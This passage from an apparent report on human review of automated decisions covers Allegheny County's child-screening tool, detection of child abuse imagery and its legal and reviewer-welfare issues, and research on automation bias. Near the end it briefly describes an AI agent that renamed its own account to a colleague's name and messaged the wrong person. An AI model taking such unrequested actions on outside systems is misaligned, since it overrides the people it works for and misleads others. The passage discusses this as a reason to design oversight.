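A "wrong" score here means one that the model would not have produced with the right inputs, so a correct score can still be wrong about a child. Some independent evidence nevertheless suggests that workers chose well. When they investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that were lower than they should have been, the county opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15 percent of the families investigated after other reports with the same displayed scores.

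Workers were a better safeguard against missing a child in danger than against investigating a family needlessly. They corrected for overstated risk only in the highest group of scores, and even there they investigated 57 percent of the reports that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. A screener may well find it easier to add an investigation than to take responsibility for dismissing a report.

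These workers still had the original records and had learned to make the decision without a score, advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for the faulty scores, which is mildly reassuring. The lack of explanations may also have helped, because workers shown a list of the model's inputs might have trusted it and stopped checking the records, although the list might also have exposed the false zeros.

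### Whether workers reduced racial disparities

More than half of the county's reports involve a Black child, though Black people make up 13.5 percent of its population. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy of relying on the tool alone and investigating every report it scored 15 or above. That policy would have led to investigations for 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when workers made the decisions using the tool.

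Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county sent the researchers a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the calculations:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers before the tool** | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
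| **Tool alone (hypothetical)** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| **Workers with the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result held with the corrected data, but the comparison between the tool alone and workers using the tool changed. The original paper had found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate. With the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better. They also question whether accuracy was a fair test, since it was based on later removals and repeat reports, which workers were not necessarily trying to predict.

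The imaginary policy is also harsher than the workers' decisions. In the corrected data, about 59 percent of Black and White children combined would have been investigated under the policy, compared with 47 percent under the workers. This lower bar for investigating could explain some of the extra gap, but probably not all of it, because in their original analysis Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 10 to 20 and found a larger gap for the tool alone at every one.

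Interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest that staff narrowed the gap by looking at the whole situation and discounting records that seemed irrelevant to the allegation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who consulted criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the present, a judgment the model could not make about old records.

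Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool was not designed to work alone, so they compare the county's decisions before and after its introduction. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, though the study's methods are open to inspection.

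Both studies can be right, because they apply to different decisions. The before-and-after comparison is relevant to a county deciding whether to give its screeners a score. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is strong evidence against replacing screeners with the score to save money.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk reports, where the default is to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of such reports rose for both races after the tool came into use, slightly more for White children. Part of the narrowing therefore came from investigating White families whom screeners would previously have left alone. Those children benefited if the investigations uncovered real danger, but an investigation can also harm a family, according to the tool's own documentation, which Cheng and colleagues quote.

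#### The criticisms and the county's replies

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes critics' argument that the welfare system watches some families too closely, and that tools such as Allegheny's build this over-surveillance into their predictions through the records they use. A family that gets counselling from a public clinic leaves county records, while one that pays a private therapist may not. In the model's second version, in November 2018, the county stopped using public assistance as an input but kept many other public records.

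Parents, lawyers and social workers raised similar concerns in discussion groups with 35 participants. In its 2024 paper, the county replied that these concerns did not appear justified and that the participants had not seen the evidence of narrower racial gaps. This answers the fear that the tool makes disparities worse, but not the objections of people who think the county should collect less data about families or give them the money it spends on models.

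The same paper reports that screeners complained of not knowing which data the tool used or how it weighed them, and that some reran it with slightly different inputs to find out. Some felt pressure to follow its recommendations or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The county cited the study of the faulty scores as evidence that staff do not follow the tool blindly. The study gives some support for this, but it covered the early months, and a supervisor's approval can become harder to get as managers get used to the score.

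The county also relied on a draft of the research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which put the reduction in the removal gap at 73 percent. The published estimate is 48 percent, which is still substantial, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, in which access to the score reduced both racial disparities in contact with child protection and children's hospitalisations for injury. Only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency there were Black, so the result on race may not apply to Allegheny.

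In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining Allegheny County's screening tool over possible discrimination against parents with disabilities. The county still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) says on its current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the score supports professional judgment and that DHS has helped other places decide whether to adopt such models.

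### Known images and new ones

Allegheny's screeners start with a call from someone worried about a child. Online companies get no such call about most of what passes through their services, so many use software to search for child sexual abuse material. American companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. Its reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC figures show that reports from online companies contained 61.8 million files that year, including 26.3 million videos.

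*Matching* finds copies of images that somebody has already identified as abuse. Software turns each image into a *hash*, a short string of digits that identifies the image but can't be used to reconstruct it, and looks for the same hash in a database of verified material. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

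A *classifier* searches for new material by estimating how likely a picture is to be an abuse image, based on the examples it was trained on. Other classifiers search text for signs that an adult is grooming a child.

Matching can only find pictures that are already in the database, so it can't find a child whose abuse began last week. Its false alarms are rare and come mainly from mistaken database entries or from different pictures with similar perceptual hashes. A mistaken entry flags everyone who has that picture, but the operator can fix all those errors by deleting the entry.

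A classifier can detect abuse images of new victims, but it has to judge the person's age and the picture's purpose. It may therefore wrongly flag a bath-time photograph or a picture of a young-looking adult, and these errors can't be fixed by deleting one entry from a list of known images.

In a hypothetical example, a company scans 100 million private pictures, 1,000 of which show abuse. Its classifier finds 900 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless pictures. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of all alarms are correct. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false alarms, the company will report about 500 harmless pictures. Reporting every alarm without review would be intolerable, but even careful review leaves many people under suspicion.

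A person can review a file at the company before it sends the report, at NCMEC, or at the police. American law requires a company to report apparent abuse material once it knows about it, but doesn't require it to search for such material or have a person look at a file before reporting it. Companies commonly have staff check what a classifier flags, but they report many matches with known images without staff viewing them.

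### The father's photographs

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described a case in which human review did take place. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked him to send photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone backed up the photographs to Google. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account, which cut off his access to his email, contacts and phone service.

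Google's software had flagged the pictures as possible abuse, and a human reviewer had to confirm this before the company reported him. The San Francisco police reviewed his searches, messages and location history and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore his account. A Google manager told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found an older video in his account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google considered a problem.

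The reviewers could judge only the picture, and the fact that mattered was in a message from the nurse. The same weakness appeared in the housing-benefit claim without a payslip. Google could have asked Mark for an explanation before closing the account, but in a case of real abuse, asking would warn the abuser, who could destroy evidence. A company could reduce this problem by reporting first, suspending only the ability to share files, and reconsidering when the police reply.

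Wrongful bans have continued. In July 2025 the BBC reported on three people whose Instagram accounts Meta had closed over alleged child sexual exploitation, and restored after journalists asked about them. An appeal process that corrects mistakes only after journalists ask about them is of little use to most people. More than 100 others told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, but these complaints don't establish an error rate, since people whom Meta banned correctly may also complain.

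### Reports the police cannot use

False or empty reports also take police time away from children in danger. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that about 48 percent described nothing criminal under German law. Some of the material in those reports may still have broken a company's rules or another country's law, so the 48 percent is not a pure error rate.

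Reports can also be accurate but of no use to police. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC more than 1 million reports, about one in twenty of all those NCMEC received. The Washington Times (2026) reports that none included a location or a suspect, and NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that none was "actionable" for police. Confirming that each image showed abuse would not have improved these reports. A reviewer would have needed to find out where each file came from, or state that its source could not be found.

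The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of how many children it has helped to protect. In a 2024 Stanford study of the CyberTipline, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues found that officers struggle to tell which of many similar-looking reports will lead to a child in danger. A short note from a reviewer, for example that a picture is new and appears to show the account holder's home, could help officers decide which report to open first.

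### Whether police may open an unviewed file

In the United States, whether a reviewer has opened a file can also determine whether police need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company employee has already opened a file, an officer can generally look at the same file without a warrant, because he learns nothing beyond what the private search revealed. Courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as such a search.

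In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had previously classified as abuse. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments before a police officer did so without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this was an unlawful search because the officer learned what the images showed, whereas Google had told the police only which category they belonged to.

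Other courts have held that an officer who opens a matched file is only confirming the match. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, in part because hash matches are so reliable that opening the file reveals almost nothing new. A California state court had also approved the search of Wilson's files. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit in New York agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

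The disagreement is partly about what a match proves. A match is very strong evidence that the file is a copy of a known image, but its value also depends on the database being right. An officer who opens the file checks both the match and the database entry. NCMEC is in a similar position to the police because the Tenth Circuit treated it as part of the government or its agent in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). If a company sends a file that nobody there has viewed, NCMEC's analysts may be unable to open it and judge how urgent it is.

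A company can avoid these problems by having an employee open each file and say so in the report. Police can also get a warrant, and a match will usually give them good grounds for one, but each warrant takes time. If companies had to open all 61.8 million files they sent in 2025 and spent only ten seconds on each, the work would take about 172,000 hours. That would require about 130 people working six hours a day for 220 days a year, each opening about 475,000 files a year. Large companies could afford this, but the job would be terrible for the reviewers.

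### What the European Union allows

European privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them voluntarily. A temporary exemption had been in force since 2021. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exemption expired on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised to continue detection anyway, according to PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images*.

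Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent during an earlier gap that began in December 2020, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The drop shows how much reporting depends on scanning, but not how many of the missing reports would have helped a child.

The EU restored the exemption in July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028, as IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* explains (the IWF, or Internet Watch Foundation, is a British charity that works to remove abuse images). The text, in Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), divides the work between software and people according to the type of error:

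- A company may report a match with known material without anyone viewing it.
- A person must confirm new material, or suspected grooming, before the company reports it.
- Companies may not scan audio, or messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".
- Companies must publish regular reports that include their error rates, users' complaints and the outcomes.

The confirmation rule requires human review where a classifier's false alarms are most common. It would not have protected Mark, because a reviewer confirmed the flag on his pictures. It also sets no standard for what reviewers must know or how long they must look. The published error rates may eventually show how often reviewers confirm a false alarm, if companies learn what the police found.

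EU rules allow a company to report a match to a known image without anyone there viewing it, but a law enforcement officer in California or New York may then need a warrant to open the file. Neither the company's software nor its reviewers can examine encrypted messages, so the company has to rely on user reports and whatever it can detect outside the messages.

### The harm to reviewers

People who review abuse material for a living can develop post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that reviewing violent and sexual content had injured them. The settlement included money for diagnosis and treatment, but it doesn't prove what caused each person's illness.

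The most effective way to protect reviewers is not to show them the images. Once a person has verified an image and its hash is in the database, software can recognise later copies without anyone viewing them. The Ninth Circuit's rule weakens this protection because it gives companies a reason to have employees open known images just so that police can open them too. Letting one verified viewing count for every exact copy would spare reviewers, but it would also mean accepting the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' view of how reliable a match is.

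When a person must view the material, companies can turn off the sound, show videos as small still frames, limit the hours of exposure and provide counselling. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, changed how images were displayed during live review work. Greyscale reduced the emotional effect, but fully blurred images were hard to work with. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, let crowd workers reveal only the parts of a blurred image they needed, and found that this reduced their exposure without making them slower or less accurate.

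Most of this evidence concerns other kinds of disturbing content, and some child-abuse decisions depend on details that these displays hide. Google's reviewers looked for redness in Mark's photographs, which would not be visible in greyscale. A company could show every picture in greyscale first and let reviewers switch to colour when they suspect a medical reason for the picture, as long as it doesn't penalise them for the extra seconds.

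## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs, and what reduces it

Google's reviewers misjudged Mark's photographs partly because they did not see the nurse's message. But reviewers also approve wrong outputs when evidence of the error is on the same screen. Psychologists call this failure automation bias, and studied it first in aviation and later in medicine, lending and hiring.

### Errors of commission and omission

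A reviewer makes a *commission error* when they follow a machine's wrong instruction, such as when a caseworker signs a rejection that the payslip contradicts. A reviewer makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem, such as a stale wage entry, because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator, following a moving target, watching gauges, and pressing a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

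Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six events that needed a response, and students with the aid missed 41 percent of these, compared with 3 percent for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65 percent of the time.

The aid still improved overall accuracy. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it, because its correct prompts prevented mistakes. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the new errors.

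The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82 percent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed bad instructions, so telling reviewers how often the software is wrong may do little good. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals also accept wrong outputs. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were also likely to "remember" confirming signs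 that had not been there. A reviewer's own account is therefore weak evidence of what she checked.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even while trying to correct it. It can affect even a reviewer who examines the whole file, because she has already seen the machine's answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

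| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate. The middle column shows that radiologists also changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions. With 30 percent of suggestions wrong, the formula for errors after review gives an error rate of about 38 percent for the inexperienced group, who would have made fewer mistakes by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group's error rate is about 29 percent, almost the same as that of the suggestions.

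These figures don't carry over directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they think is from a machine. A hospital would also probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. With a more accurate product, radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions, but they might catch a smaller share of them.

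Experience helped more in a smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, the share that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 percent without the marks to 23 percent with them. The share did not change for the most experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 ratings of these scans, so the percentages are imprecise, but together the two studies suggest that giving the checking to the most junior staff is risky.

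### Rare errors, hurry and fading skill

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

In the earlier example, the city's reviewers would probably have changed when the developer halved the software's error rate, although the example assumed they stayed the same. With half as many errors to find, they might well have caught a smaller share of them.

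It also means that laboratory tests can overstate how well reviewers perform in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how radiologists respond when cancer is common, using a set of mammograms in which half came from women with cancer. By contrast, screening in the AI-supported arm of the MASAI trial found cancer in about six women per thousand.

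In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure makes all of this worse. Deferring to the software can be a rational response to productivity targets, he argues, because checking takes time and managers reward speed. In his experiments, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people missed even obvious errors. A deployer that tests its reviewers only in their first week would not notice this growing reliance.

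Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to disagree. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But a fall of this size in routine work deserves a follow-up. The finding is most relevant to new staff, who may never have made the decision unaided.

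### Blame for overriding

Approving an output is safer for a reviewer than overriding it, because if the output is wrong, she shares the blame with the software, its developer and whoever bought the system. If she overrides a correct output, she alone is responsible, and the log records her name.

Suppose that a wrong override gets a caseworker into five times as much trouble with her manager as a wrong approval. If she wants to avoid trouble, she will override only when she is more than 83 percent sure that the software is wrong. If the blame were equal, she would override whenever she was more than 50 percent sure. She may therefore approve outputs that she thinks are probably wrong, even if she has no automation bias.

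Some organisations build this imbalance into their procedures. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) notes that some American courts treat a risk score as the default and require judges to justify departing from it. Like the justifications that Avola's users must write, this requirement discourages careless overrides but makes agreeing quicker and safer.

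### People who trust the machine too little

Some experiments have found that people follow an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports this result in all three of its experiments, which were run in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made hypothetical decisions with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

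This does not contradict the flight-simulator results. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. People may defer too readily to advice from either source. Spatola likewise found that human experts swayed people's judgments more than algorithms did. If this is right, replacing the software's recommendation with a junior colleague's would not solve the problem.

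In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. They did not find this pattern in their third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

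Green and Chen found something similar among Americans who estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They measured how much an algorithm's risk score influenced participants, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants. A single average for "trust in the algorithm" would not have shown this difference.

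Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), warn doctors about algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. Earlier research reviewed by Green and Chen found that people forgive another person's mistake more easily than an algorithm's. The European professionals in the hiring and lending experiment described earlier also leaned towards aversion. Aversion raises the false-override rate, so a campaign to make reviewers more sceptical can easily replace wrongly accepted outputs with wrongly overridden ones.

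### When the software is better than the reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments to see whether people and AI do better together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers do (g = −0.27).

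The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination was better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that gave people the same kind of help on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
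|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27 percent of the time on both tasks. With the birds, people removed 17 more errors per hundred cases than they introduced, but with the hotel reviews they introduced four more than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to trust themselves.

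Deployers are most likely to automate a decision when the software makes it better than their staff do, and in those cases giving a reviewer the final say tends to reduce accuracy. This weakens the case for human review. But results varied widely around the averages, and many experiments gave the reviewer and the software the same information. A caseworker who can telephone an employer has access to information the software lacks, and she may be better at judging whether a wage entry is out of date even if she is worse at estimating income. The experiments also measured only performance on the task, not the value of a hearing.

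Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*. They covered 420 papers, nearly all new, and found almost the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on far less evidence. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the result is similar to the earlier one, which the researchers produced by hand, so a gross error is less likely.

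Both analyses suggest dividing the work between the person and the AI. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation so far, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance. In the housing example, the software could add up the income and the caseworker could check whether each job still existed, instead of both judging the whole claim.

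### Judging the case before seeing the output

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own decisions before they see the software's answer. Green and Chen tested this online with 1,156 people who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. Each person read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of release or the applicant would default.

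The table shows how far each arrangement closed the gap between people working alone (0) and the algorithm working alone (1).

| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm's score with the profile** | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| **The profile first, then the score, with a chance to revise** | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| **The score with the profile, then the true outcome of each case** | 0.01 | 0.33 |

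Making an estimate before seeing the score worked best in both settings, and it reduced the racial difference in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the benefit came from practice, because these participants' first estimates were better than the estimates of participants who never saw any scores.

These gains are smaller than they look. On the underlying accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, judging first raised the average for defendants from 0.774 to 0.782. It did not make participants better at telling good advice from bad, which is what a reviewer is there to do. They still did not rely less on the score when it was worse, and they still did worse than the algorithm.

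Reviewers who judge each case before seeing the software's answer must make a second decision once they see it, and they lose any time saved by starting from that answer. Green and Chen's participants were members of the public, and judges or loan officers might behave differently. The MASAI trial gave its radiologists a similar instruction but did not test its effect separately.

Making a first judgment doesn't stop reviewers from deferring to the AI once they see its output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is its purpose. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A deployer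 that asks for a first judgment should log it, so that auditors can see which way reviewers changed their judgments and whether they had a reason.

Judging first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions significantly more than showing explanations did.

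Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In an office, staff who dislike a delay will look for ways around it, such as typing any answer just to see the software's, and the reviewers who most need help may gain least. A trial with paid staff over several months would show whether the designs still help.

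### Explanations and training

Many deployers show reviewers an explanation, such as a list of the factors that raised or lowered a score. The evidence that this helps is weak and inconsistent. Explanations did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment, and they made no significant difference across the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This may be because generative AI can produce explanations in plain words, or because of some other feature of the experiments that used explanations.

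Spatola cites research that may explain the mixed results. Explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. A caseworker can compare "Includes €1,400 a month from a warehouse job, last confirmed in March" with a payslip in a few seconds, but "Employment income increased the score by 0.3" contains nothing she can check.

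Training can help, but only if it explains automation bias. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies on the flight simulator. Telling students that they *must* verify every instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Students who learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

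The training made no difference to omission errors. This is a serious limit for a deployer whose staff see only the cases that software has flagged, because a trained reviewer may question those flags but won't look for cases the software missed. The experiment also tested students soon after the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. A short briefing may still be worthwhile because it takes little time.

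### A second reviewer

Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiment either. Pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had arithmetic problems to do, which simulates a busy office fairly well. But the pair shared one screen and saw the same prompts, so the experiment did not test *blind* second review, in which each person decides without seeing the other's answer or the software's.

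Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the mathematics of software testing to explain why it matters that reviewers form their own view before seeing the machine's verdict. If the machine and the reviewer tend to fail on different cases, few errors get past both. A reviewer who sees the verdict first is more likely to fail on the same cases as the machine.

Blind reviewers can also miss the same errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the software's errors are easy to spot and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70 percent. Each reviewer then misses 40 percent of all errors. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, both miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates (0.4 × 0.4) would give only 16 percent.

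Even so, cutting the share of errors missed from 40 percent to 25 percent is a large improvement, if someone with good judgment settles the disagreements. A second reviewer also roughly doubles the cost of review. European breast screening programs already pay for one, but a city could reserve second reviews for cases where the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the added expense. Where possible, the city should also give the second reviewer different evidence, for example by having one reviewer read the file and the other telephone the employer.

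### Planted errors

Seeded cases can measure reviewers, and they can also make errors less rare, so that reviewers keep expecting to find one. Airports do this with *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away whether she spotted it.

Laboratory work supports the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people who rarely see a target become too ready to answer "nothing there", but can still tell a target from a harmless object as well as before. Several attempts to correct this failed. The one that worked added short bursts of practice, with many targets and full feedback, between long stretches in which targets were rare.

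Seeding cases makes people readier to raise an alarm but no better at spotting problems, so it should increase false alarms as well as catches. A false alarm in an airport means opening a bag, but in a benefits office it may mean overturning a correct decision, so the city would have to watch both rates. Airports show that seeded cases are practical in daily work, but real weapons are so rare in baggage that it is hard to measure how many more weapons screeners find as a result.

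Planted test cases take up reviewers' time. If 15 of the 300 cases that the city's reviewers handle each day were planted, at 12 minutes each, they would take up three of the 60 hours spent on review. Staff may also resent the tests, especially if managers use the results to punish people instead of to fix the queue.

Green and Chen's participants did worse when they learned the true outcome of each case, and when judging defendants, they did no better than people who never saw the algorithm. After the first result, many began to predict risks of 0 or 100 percent. A borrower with a 30 percent risk of default will either default or not, so one outcome is very little evidence of whether 30 percent was a good estimate. A planted case has a known right answer, such as a job that ended in March, so reviewers can see more clearly from feedback whether they were right.

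### Lighter workloads, and fewer approvals for AI agents

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) offer some of the most direct evidence that workload matters. In a flight simulator, participants monitored an automated system for failures while also steering and managing fuel. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, they became much worse at noticing failures after about 20 minutes. They noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

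This suggests giving reviewers blocks of time for review alone, as well as limiting the number of cases. The extra staffing is easy to calculate (27 reviewers instead of ten in the earlier example). The benefit is harder to estimate, because the city can't tell from a result with students at a simulator how many more errors a caseworker catches in 12 minutes than in six. It could find out by giving comparable batches of seeded cases to reviewers under different time limits.

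The problem is worse for people who supervise AI agents, since a single task may involve a hundred actions. Wang and colleagues found that in failed runs, the visible symptom typically appeared about two-thirds of a run after the original error. A person who looks only when something seems wrong would have to search back through most of the log. The agents' own responses to problems didn't remove the underlying error in any of the 95 runs. The study included no human supervisors, so it can't show how many of these errors a person would have caught.

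The case of the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", a colleague's name, suggests where to put an approval step. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent: renaming the account and sending a message to the wrong colleague. If the system had asked for approval before every action, a supervisor would have faced 98 requests, nearly all harmless, and people stop reading requests under those conditions. If it had asked only before changes to other systems, she would have seen two requests, starting with the name change.

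### Written reasons for agreeing

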